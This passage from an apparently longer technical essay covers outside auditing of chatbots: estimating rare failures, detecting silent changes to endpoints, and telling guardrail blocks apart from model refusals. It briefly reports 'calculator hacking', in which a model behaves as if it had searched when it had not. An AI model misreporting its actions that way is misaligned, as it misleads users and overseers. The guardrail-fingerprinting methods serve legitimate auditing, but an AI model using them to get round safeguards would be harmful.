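The proof has a mistake in the step that corrects the loss estimates for the probe's errors. Suppose 10% of the inputs are triggers, which always cause a loss of 1, and the other inputs cause no loss. The true average loss is 0.1, but with this probe the corrected estimate is about 0.012, however many samples the tester collects.

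The theorem also assumes the tester has deployment inputs, so a tester who can grade the model's answers doesn't need the probe. The tester could get the same accuracy by sending 738 of those inputs to the model and averaging the losses. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound that Srivastava uses in the proof.

### Drawing prompts from real use

A real tester can therefore try to obtain deployment traffic instead of assuming it is out of reach. In the worked example, one deployment input in ten contains the trigger, so 29 prompts from real use would give the tester a 95% chance of including it at least once. The same chance would require about 30,000 prompts from the original test source.

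Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team compared the predicted rates with the newer model's actual rates after release. Across three releases, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

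Individual forecasts could still be far off. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a tester most needs a forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, not from using old conversations.

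Outside testers can't see a company's private traffic, but they can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For six categories connected with agentic use, in which the model carries out tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. These checks cover only OpenAI's models because the comparison required OpenAI's own traffic.

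The same counting rule applies when the tester replays real conversations. With 100,000 conversations, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 0.003% of the time. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. It would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Old conversations also cannot contain a trigger that didn't exist when people wrote them, such as a mention of a later event.

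### Estimating exceptions too rare to count

Several methods estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen, but many need more than query access. Angell and colleagues, for example, use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

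Reichherzer and colleagues need only token probabilities, but from two versions of a model, one before and one after the training that was meant to make it safer. They reverse the effect of that training and exaggerate the reversal until failures are common, then measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back. With about 1,000 graded answers per batch, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. They also tested importance sampling, which did well when a failure could take only one form. On one programming task, where the exaggerated model's failures were different from the real ones, importance sampling underestimated the true rate by a factor of about 77, while extrapolation overestimated it by 31%. Elsewhere, one extrapolated estimate was too high by a factor of five and another was too low by a factor of about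 eight.

For still rarer events, some researchers model the activations. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduces two methods that use importance sampling over inputs and two that extrapolate from activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and warns that one activation-based method can be biased when the activations are not normally distributed.

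*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), from Anthropic, describes a method closer to what a tester can do with queries. The method estimates the probability p that each test prompt produces a given behaviour, and uses the highest values to predict how high p will go among many more prompts. In the paper's model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt, the one with the highest p, by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, −ln p will be 5.18 for 10,000 prompts, where the worst prompt produces the behaviour about 0.6% of the time, and 3.89 for 100,000, where it does so about 2% of the time.

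Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000 requests for help with dangerous substances, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They assumed that the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones, so Srivastava's passive bound still applies. In most of the experiments they also calculated p from token probabilities. With query access alone, the tester has to repeat each prompt many times, and at 100 answers each, 1,000 prompts require 100,000 queries. The extra queries can be worthwhile because they allow an estimate of the worst prompt, which a single answer to each prompt cannot provide. But the method fits a trend to the ten highest probabilities, so it cannot be used if the system has refused every time.

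The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. To estimate how often replies exceed 10,000 tokens, a tester might first find the length that 10% of replies exceed, say 800 tokens. The tester then varies the prompts that produced those longer replies, keeps only variants whose replies also exceed 800 tokens, and finds the length that 10% of these replies exceed. If 30% of the replies exceed 10,000 tokens after two such steps, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. Estimating an event ten times rarer takes only one more batch of queries, whereas plain counting would need ten times as many queries in total. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 queries.

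The saving in queries depends on having a measure that rises gradually towards the event. Length does, but "refused or helped" has only two values, so a tester of refusals would need a finer score, such as how much of the dangerous information an answer contains. Even a finer score would not help if one prompt triggers full compliance while all its neighbours get ordinary refusals. The method's prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

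## Testing whether the policy stays the same over time

To test whether a policy has changed, a tester can ask the same questions in two different months and compare the answers. Because a chatbot answers partly at random, the tester needs to ask each question many times in each month and compare the distributions of answers. The tester also needs to know what makes answers vary when the policy hasn't changed.

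### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token i that could come next, it computes a score z_i, called a logit. The software then picks a token at random, with probability

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

T is the temperature, a setting that users can often choose. Lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Suppose a chatbot's first token is one of two, and that token decides whether it refuses. If the refusing token has a 70% chance at temperature 1, it has an 84% chance at temperature 0.5. A tester who used different temperatures in the two months would see the refusal rate change even if the model had stayed the same.

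The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit, because the logits themselves fluctuate. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an example from the forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines, which mainly blames changes in server load, whereas many people blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order.

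Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, add that successive requests are likely to go to different processors. They repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the probabilities it returned for the next token varied around steady averages. Such variation rarely matters when one token is far more probable than the rest, but when two are almost tied, it can change which is more probable, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

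### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of whole answers. To check for change over time, a tester would collect the two samples at different times and compare them.

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each.
2. A month later, send the same prompts with the same settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same character.
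4. Average these counts for pairs within the first month, pairs within the second month, and pairs with one answer from each. The score is the sum of the two within-month averages minus twice the between-month average.
5. Shuffle the answers between the months many times and recalculate the score. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles score as high as the real data, report a change. This is a permutation test, and it gives a false alarm at most 1% of the time.

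Suppose each answer to the question about the neighbour's door is either a fixed refusal or a fixed explanation, and the two texts don't match at any position. A pair of identical answers then counts as 1 and any other pair as 0. If the refusal rate falls from 70% in the first month to 60% in the second, the average over pairs is 0.58 within the first month, 0.52 within the second and 0.54 between them. The score is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. If the rate had stayed at 70%, all three averages would be 0.58 and the score would be zero, apart from sampling error.

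In simulations with about ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. The alterations included watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. The test was much worse at detecting weights stored in 16 bits instead of 32. It could detect further training even when the training material was unrelated to the prompts. After Llama-3 8B was trained on one pass through a set of programming examples, the test detected the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

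In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Each set of prompts cost between $0.14 and $0.93 on the most expensive endpoint. Eleven endpoints gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. However, the audit compared each endpoint with Meta's weights, not with its own earlier answers, so an endpoint that had run the same altered model since its launch would fail despite never having changed.

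The test can also miss a difference completely, because it compares each position separately. If one system answers "aa" or "bb" with equal probability and another does the same with "ab" or "ba", both produce each letter half the time at each position, and the expected score is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because stricter comparisons need more answers. For example, a test that counts only exact matches provides almost no information when answers are long and never repeat.

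### Comparing the endpoint with a trusted copy

If the developer has published the model's weights, a tester can run a trusted local copy and compare the endpoint with it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends 100 prompts to the endpoint once each and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy. The local copy then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens.

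The tester then ranks the endpoint's answer by score among the local ones. If it scores higher than 45 of the 100, its rank is 0.45, with ties broken at random. If the endpoint runs the same model as the local copy, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the models differ. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

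Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that answered some requests with an altered model, and averaged the detection rate as the share of those requests varied from none to all. The average was 86% to 90% when the alteration was a hidden system prompt meant to remove the model's safeguards. It was 39% to 64% for models quantized to 4 bits, and only 5% to 13% at 8 bits, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%. So finding no difference is poor evidence that a provider hasn't quantized its model.

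Zhu and colleagues also ran Gao's test on the same systems. On Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B, Gao's test reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test did so in 19% of them. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, Gao's test reported a difference in 21% of trials. A tester who counts exact text as the output could call the missing space a real change, but it has nothing to do with refusals.

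The rank test can check an open-weight model on any date without answers from an earlier month. An outsider cannot use it on a model whose weights are secret.

### Watching prompts on which two tokens tie

Gao's test takes about 250 answers per check, which becomes expensive when checking many endpoints every hour. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only 15 one-token answers. They use border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token.

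If only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by g, the leading token has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). Suppose an update raises g by 0.01. The table shows how that probability changes on a prompt where the tokens were tied and on one where the leading token was ahead by 0.1.

| Temperature | Tied before the update | Ahead by 0.1 before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 52.5% → 52.7% |
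| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 99.995% → 99.998% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% (to many decimal places) |

At temperature 1, neither prompt is much use. At 0.001, the tied prompt goes from an even split to almost always giving the same token, while the other prompt shows nothing. Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change. With two tokens it comes to

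SNR² = p(1 − p)d² / T²,

where p is the probability of the leading token and d is how fast g moves as the weights change. If the tokens are tied, p is ½ at every temperature, so p(1 − p) stays at ¼ and the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If they aren't tied, p(1 − p) is roughly e^(−g/T). That shrinks much faster than T² does, so the ratio falls to zero. An update that moved both tied logits by the same amount would have d = 0 and would not show up on that prompt, but Chauvin and colleagues prove that almost every direction of change in the weights avoids this.

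Border inputs are common, even though two logits should almost never be exactly equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to the fluctuations that make temperature-zero answers vary. To find border inputs, they send very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. If a prompt is evenly split between two tokens, three tries have a 75% chance of producing both. They then send each chosen prompt another 50 times to record how often each token appears.

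They searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts, and including endpoints that had to produce some reasoning before answering, they found at least one on 78%. The method can't monitor the remaining endpoints unless a longer search or a higher temperature turns up a border input. Border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another, so the tester has to search again for each model.

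For monitoring, the researchers used an earlier set of 93 endpoints and found border inputs on 53 of them. Each day for 23 days, they sent each endpoint up to five border inputs, three times each. They found lasting changes on eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, though the researchers had chosen cheap endpoints.

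They also tried the method on open models that they had altered, some only slightly. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method scored the altered one higher about 90% of the time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. A temperature-zero version of Gao's test reached 88% but would cost $67 a year.

### From ten identical tokens to a conclusion

Suppose a border input gave "Yes" 25 times and "No" 25 times last month, and this month it gives "Yes" ten times in a row. If the split is still even, the probability of getting the same answer ten times is 2 × (½)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2%. But 50 answers only estimate last month's split, and a permutation test allows for this uncertainty. If the tester shuffles all 60 answers and labels ten of them "this month", those ten are identical about 0.25% of the time, so the evidence of a change is nearly as strong.

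Three answers would be far weaker evidence, because three identical tokens turn up 25% of the time by chance. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the differences over all the border inputs they monitored on an endpoint. They counted a change only if the average stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule reduces false alarms but misses an update that the provider reverses after two days.

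Waiting for ten identical answers can also miss a partial change. If an update raises the share of "Yes" answers from 50% to 90%, ten answers will all agree only about 35% of the time.

A tester who watches many prompts is more likely to see a coincidence. With 100 border inputs, the chance that at least one gives ten identical tokens is about 18% even if nothing has changed. Over 30 daily checks, the tester should expect about six such runs. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. Keeping the overall rate at 5% across 100 prompts means allowing each prompt a rate of only 0.05%, so the tester needs to see 12 identical tokens instead of ten before reporting a change. For 100 prompts on each of 30 days, the tester needs to see 17. Gao and colleagues applied the same correction when they combined results from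 three sets of prompts.

When a prompt returns ten identical tokens, the tester could also send it ten more times before concluding that the policy has changed. If the split is still even, the chance that all ten new answers match the old ones is 1 in 1,024. With six false alarms a month, fewer than 1% of months would then include a false confirmation, and only the prompts that raised an alarm would need extra queries.

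### Using token probabilities

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. With this grey-box access, monitoring needs even fewer queries, because each one gives several precise numbers instead of one random token. In their work on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the returned probabilities. They average these for each token within each of two periods, then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They use a permutation test to check whether this difference exceeds the usual fluctuations.

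At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, though not every endpoint for the whole period. With so many comparisons, a 5% threshold would have produced many false alarms, so they reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original weights.

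Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Comparing users and sessions

A fixed policy also treats all users alike. A tester can check this with the same tests by comparing samples from different accounts instead of different months, but has to keep everything else equal. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a provider might switch to a lighter model at busy times. If the tester used one account in the morning and the other in the evening, such a switch would look like a difference between users.

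To avoid this, the tester can send queries in pairs, one from each account at nearly the same moment, and flip a coin to decide which goes first. Both queries should use the same prompt and settings, and each should start a fresh conversation with any memory feature turned off, because earlier messages are part of the policy's input. Whoever grades the answers should not know which account they came from. In the permutation test, the tester swaps the account labels within each pair, so that every comparison is between answers from the same time.

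A difference between two accounts does not show what caused it. Suppose a tester suspects that paying customers get fewer refusals than free users. A thousand queries from one account of each kind could show that these two accounts get different treatment, but the provider might be trying out a new version on a random selection of accounts. The tester needs several accounts of each kind and has to test the difference by shuffling the paid and free labels among whole accounts, not individual answers. With three accounts of each kind, there are only 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even if payment made no difference, there would be a 10% chance that all the accounts of one kind got fewer refusals than all those of the other. With four of each, there are 70 ways, and the chance is about 3%.

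The number of accounts also limits what the tester can find. If a provider gives a new version to 10% of accounts, the tester needs 29 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one has it, however many queries the tester sends from each account.

To compare sessions on one account, the tester can open 20 conversations, repeat the same exchange in each, and then ask the same final question. By repeating this at different times of day, the tester can see whether answers vary more between times than within them. A fault may affect only some requests. In their work on border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. If a fault affects requests at random at that peak rate, 18 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, but the tester needs more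 to tell that its answer is unusual. A fault that keeps affecting the same accounts or conversations could be missing from all 18.

### What a detected change leaves open

A model's answers can change because of new weights, a new system prompt, different hardware or software, or a router that sends requests to another model. The tests can pick up any of these changes. In 2025, for example, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times. The company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A tester with query access could have seen the answers shift but could not have told that the system prompt was responsible.

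Hardware can have a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on another type of processor, they found a difference with Gao's test in 8% to 14% of trials, more than the 5% expected by chance. In one change that log-probability tracking detected, the tokens were different but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers thought the provider had probably made a superficial change to the software that converts between text and tokens.

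Other evidence can help narrow down why the outputs changed. A changelog may announce a new model. If the billed length of a fixed prompt jumps on the day the outputs change, the hidden text ahead of the prompt has probably changed, or the provider now splits text into tokens differently. If several companies offer the same open-weight model and only one endpoint changes, the cause is more likely to be at that company than in the published weights.

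The tester also can't assume that refusals have changed. An update might alter the next token after "x" without changing the answer to the question about the neighbour's door. To find out, the tester has to compare refusal rates directly, which takes many more queries. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester needs about 360 fresh conversations in each month for that one question. It therefore makes sense to monitor border inputs every day, which takes few queries, and run the larger test when the responses to them change.

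The larger test still needs a regular schedule, because refusals can change while the answers to every border input stay the same. Suppose the company adds a filter that blocks any question about locks but lets everything else through to the same model. A one-token prompt such as "x" would still get its usual answers, but someone locked out of their own house who asked about the lock would now get a refusal. A null result covers only the prompts, accounts and times that the tester sampled, and the test may have missed a small change even there.

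## Finding out which component wrote a refusal

A filter that blocks every question about locks makes a chatbot refuse more often without changing the model behind it. To find out whether a separate component enforces a policy, a tester has to work out where the refusals come from. A commercial system may have several possible sources. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it protects its models against cyber abuse with refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse.

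### Four paths and their traces

Suppose a chatbot replies "I can't help with that" to the question about the neighbour's door. The refusal could have come about in any of four ways.

- A guardrail blocked the question before the model received it. The reply may arrive quickly, use the same words every time and carry an error or stop code. The bill may show no output tokens.
- The model wrote the refusal. It arrives as ordinary text and may mention details of the request, such as the neighbour.
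- A filter stopped the model's answer on the way out. If the service streams its answers, meaning that it sends the text as the model writes it, the user may see a few sentences and then a break.
- A router sent the question to a second model, which refused. The style may change in the middle of the conversation.

Response time is a poor guide to which of these happened. An input guardrail can refuse quickly because the model writes nothing, but the model can also write a short refusal quickly. At 50 tokens a second, it takes eight seconds to write a 400-token answer and 0.16 seconds to write an eight-token refusal. The tester should therefore compare refusals with other short replies, such as one-word answers to harmless questions.

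OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra automated check can also delay a response, which then continues if the check finds it safe. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra could slow, pause or stop even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A break in the middle of an answer is better evidence, because models seldom stop mid-sentence on their own. The tester still has to rule out a lost connection and the limit on answer length. The break can also be invisible without streaming. For example, if a developer has turned on Anthropic's fallback to a second model, the non-streamed response leaves out whatever the first model wrote before the classifier stopped it, although the usage record still lists the discarded tokens.

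### Why canned wording is weak evidence

Suppose 20 different requests all get the reply "I can't help with that", word for word. A guardrail with one stored message would always produce this result. But a model can also learn a stock phrase in training. If it used that phrase in 95% of its refusals, it would produce 20 in a row about 36% of the time, so the identical replies would be less than three times as likely from the guardrail as from the model. If it used the phrase only half the time, it would produce such a run about once in a million attempts, but the tester doesn't know how often this model uses it. A low temperature would also make the model repeat itself more.

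Varied wording doesn't rule out a guardrail either. The guardrail may return one of several stored messages, or the app may use a language model to write an apology whenever a guardrail blocks a request.

### Codes that name the component

One query can show which component wrote a refusal if the model's developer discloses what happened, while without that disclosure even a hundred refusals with the same wording can't. In Anthropic's API, the stop reason field reads "refusal" only when a classifier has intervened. When a request fails an input or copyright check, the program that sent it gets error 400. When the model itself refuses, the response is ordinary text.

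The stop reason is better evidence than the wording because it comes from the system that handled the request and records what that system did.

The codes differ between companies. OpenAI's developer reference lists "content_filter" as the reason a response ended if the company's filters removed content. It also lists a separate "refusal" field with its own token probabilities, which suggests that the field holds words the model generated. So "refusal" seems to mean the model's own words in OpenAI's interface, but it means a classifier's decision in Anthropic's stop reason. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records a final classifier refusal from Claude as "content_filter", so testers should save the original response as well as the tool's summary.

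A tester can compare an unexplained refusal with one known to come from a classifier. In 2025, Anthropic gave developers a test string that triggered a classifier refusal, so they could see how their own app handled one. Comparing models can also help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Fable 5 includes the safety classifiers and Mythos 5 does not, so a refusal from Mythos 5 cannot have come from them.

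### Finding a second model

Some services also disclose when a second model has answered. With Anthropic's fallback, the response includes the name of the model that wrote it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. Later turns that go straight to the second model have no marker, because no classifier declined them, but they still include the model's name. Users of the Claude app see a notice and a label with the second model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

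Fallback also makes refusals depend on how busy the service is. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the first model's refusal instead of trying the second. The same question could therefore get an answer at a quiet hour and a refusal at a busy one, even if the classifier and both models haven't changed.

OpenAI has also used routing. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that sent suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Developers could check their request logs to see which model had responded, but notices to users appeared first in a test version of one program. In ChatGPT, a router tested in 2025 could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active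 model when asked. The Decoder reported that users had identified one of the models behind the router as "gpt-5-chat-safety".

A switch that lasts for one message is hard to detect by other means. Parikh's one-word questions can identify a model, but a question like "Name a sound" isn't emotional, so the router would probably leave it with the usual model. The tester would have to compare the style of answers to sensitive questions with the style of known answers from each candidate model.

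### What a code leaves open

An error code may not show why the safeguard acted. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the error "cyber_policy" can mean either that a classifier flagged the current request or that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access from a user or a whole organisation because of earlier requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an "identifier blocked" error on all of a user's GPT-5 requests after suspicious biological or chemical activity.

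A test for dangerous behaviour can therefore cause some of the refusals it records. If a tester sends 200 dangerous requests from one account and the last 50 all fail, those 50 may have failed regardless of their content. Sending a harmless question after every ten requests would help the tester detect this. If the service starts rejecting the harmless questions too, the account has probably lost access, and the tester should discard all refusals after the last harmless question that got an answer.

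The absence of a refusal code is weaker evidence than its presence, because companies may have safeguards they don't report. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a repost of a company statement, quotes Anthropic as calling its decision to use invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promising to make them visible. While they were invisible, a tester who saw no refusal code could not rule out a safeguard. *Path to Astra* also mentions "activation classifiers", which read the model's internal computations, so even a disclosed safeguard may not be a separate program that sees only text.

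A tester who reaches a model through another company's product may not see the error code. In *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error*, a post on a Microsoft forum, a developer reports that a routine search for industrial safety equipment set off a content filter on Microsoft's cloud service. Users of the finished product might not see the error code that the developer saw.

### Counting a guardrail's share of refusals

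Researchers who run the guardrail themselves can tell its refusals from the model's without a developer's help. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed a guardrail called WildGuard in front of two open models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. WildGuard either passes a request to the model unchanged or blocks it and returns a fixed refusal. The model never receives a blocked request, so no request can be counted as both blocked by WildGuard and refused by the model.

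The researchers sent 100 disguised harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise. They counted blocks by searching for the exact text of WildGuard's refusal. They then used a language model to judge which of the remaining answers were refusals.

In one combination, the guardrail WildGuard blocked 28 requests and passed 72 to InternVL3, which refused 34 of them. WildGuard therefore accounted for 28 of the system's 62 refusals, or 45%. That share was very different when WildGuard received different input.

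| What WildGuard read | Blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that a results table would describe all three settings the same way. WildGuard reads only text, so it had nothing to classify when the request was in an image. The 99% figure could not arise in real use, because the evaluators gave WildGuard the undisguised request, which no deployed guardrail has. They found that released testing software makes this easy to do by accident.

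The ranges within the middle row mean little because the samples are small. With 62 refusals, a share of 45% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and narrowing that to five points would take about 380 refusals. The differences between the rows are far too large to be chance. When the researchers collected data for the two text settings again, they found 28–30 blocks and 33–45 model refusals in one, and 98 blocks and 1 model refusal in the other.

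The count of model refusals is less certain than the count of blocks, because identifying a refusal takes judgement, while a block exactly matches WildGuard's stored text. In the combination with 28 blocks, a separate judge rated 48 answers harmful. Since only 72 requests reached the model, at least ten of its answers must have been counted as both refusals and harmful.

A guardrail's share also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. WildGuard acts first, so its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. In that combination, InternVL3 gave harmful answers to 57 of the 100 requests without WildGuard and 48 with it, so WildGuard's 28 blocks reduced the number of harmful answers by only nine.

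Two systems with similar refusal rates can get their refusals from different components. With a guardrail that reads images, a system built on InternVL3 refused 100 out of 100 harmful requests in images, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. With a guardrail that reads only text, the system refused 91 out of 100, and all of those refusals came from the model. If an engineer replaced the model with a more compliant one, the first system would probably still refuse these requests, but the second would lose its only protection against them.

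The counting works because Zhang and colleagues knew WildGuard's refusal text in advance. An outsider wouldn't know it, and searching for similar phrases would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks. The method is also less informative when the filter is on the output, because the filter can replace an answer that was already a refusal. The tester would then count a block without learning that the model had refused too.

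### Recognising a block from outside

In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) develop a method for a tester who starts with no knowledge of the system. It uses the response's wording, its timing, and technical details such as error codes. Mindgard, the security company that did the research with Lancaster University, summarizes the main steps in a piece also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026).

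1. Send ten harmless prompts to see how the system normally responds.
2. Send three sets of ten malicious prompts, each covering a different kind of misuse. The prompts should be likely to set off a guardrail but unlikely to make the model itself refuse.
3. Compare the responses to the harmless and malicious prompts with statistical tests.
4. Record the features that changed, and use this "fingerprint" to classify later refusals.

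For features such as error codes, the comparison uses Fisher's exact test. Suppose five of ten malicious prompts return an error and none of the ten harmless ones do. If the kind of prompt made no difference, the chance that all five errors would fall among the malicious prompts is 252/15,504, or about 1.6%. If all ten malicious prompts and none of the harmless ones returned an error, the chance would be 1 in 184,756.

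The researchers tested the method on 162 systems, which combined nine guardrails, six ways of blocking and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). With 40 prompts per system, it detected a guardrail in all of them. Codes and other technical details alone revealed a guardrail in 67% of the systems, as one would expect if two of the six ways of blocking left no trace in those details. A language model that judged only the text of the replies detected a guardrail in 86%, but it also reported one in a third of the tests on unprotected systems.

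The full method produced no false positives on the unprotected systems, but it is unclear how much that proves. If the test included only one unprotected system for each of the three models, a method that wrongly flagged half of all unprotected systems would still have a one in eight chance of flagging none of them. Timing was the least reliable signal, because unprotected models sometimes gave shorter answers to malicious prompts.

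On 100 new prompts, the fingerprints separated guardrail blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. F1 combines the share of real blocks that the method finds with the share of reported blocks that are real, and it is 100% only if both shares are. Five of the nine guardrails had perfect scores, so if 98% is a simple average over guardrails, the other four averaged about 95.5%.

These are strong results for 40 queries, but the researchers built the systems and chose the six ways of blocking. A commercial service might use a guardrail whose stored message matches the model's most common refusal and whose responses include no code. The fingerprint would then rely almost entirely on timing.

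Even a small error rate can distort a count of guardrail blocks when blocks are rare. Suppose a chatbot has refused 1,000 requests, 20 of them because of a guardrail, and the method recognises 98% of blocks but mistakes 2% of model refusals for blocks. A tester using it would count about 39 blocks, roughly half of them false. Correcting the count requires knowing the method's error rates on that chatbot, and measuring those requires some refusals whose source is already certain.

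Sometimes a tester can also identify the guardrail by name. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that queries can reveal whether a system uses one of four open-source guardrails on its input or output. The tester could then download that guardrail and study its decisions directly, although the company may have trained its copy further. For a proprietary guardrail, the tester would have to build a surrogate from its answers.

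## Testing whether refusals follow a rule

If a system's refusals follow a rule, somebody can write down a rule that predicts which requests it will refuse next. Knowing which component wrote a refusal doesn't let a tester predict this. The tester can check whether refusals follow a rule in four steps.

1. Write down a candidate rule, such as "refuse help with entering a building without the owner's consent". Two people who read it should sort the same requests the same way.
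2. Collect new prompts and record what the rule predicts for each one before sending any.
3. Send the prompts and label each answer as a refusal or as help, without looking at the prediction.
4. Score a rival rule on the same prompts.

### Why fitting past refusals proves little

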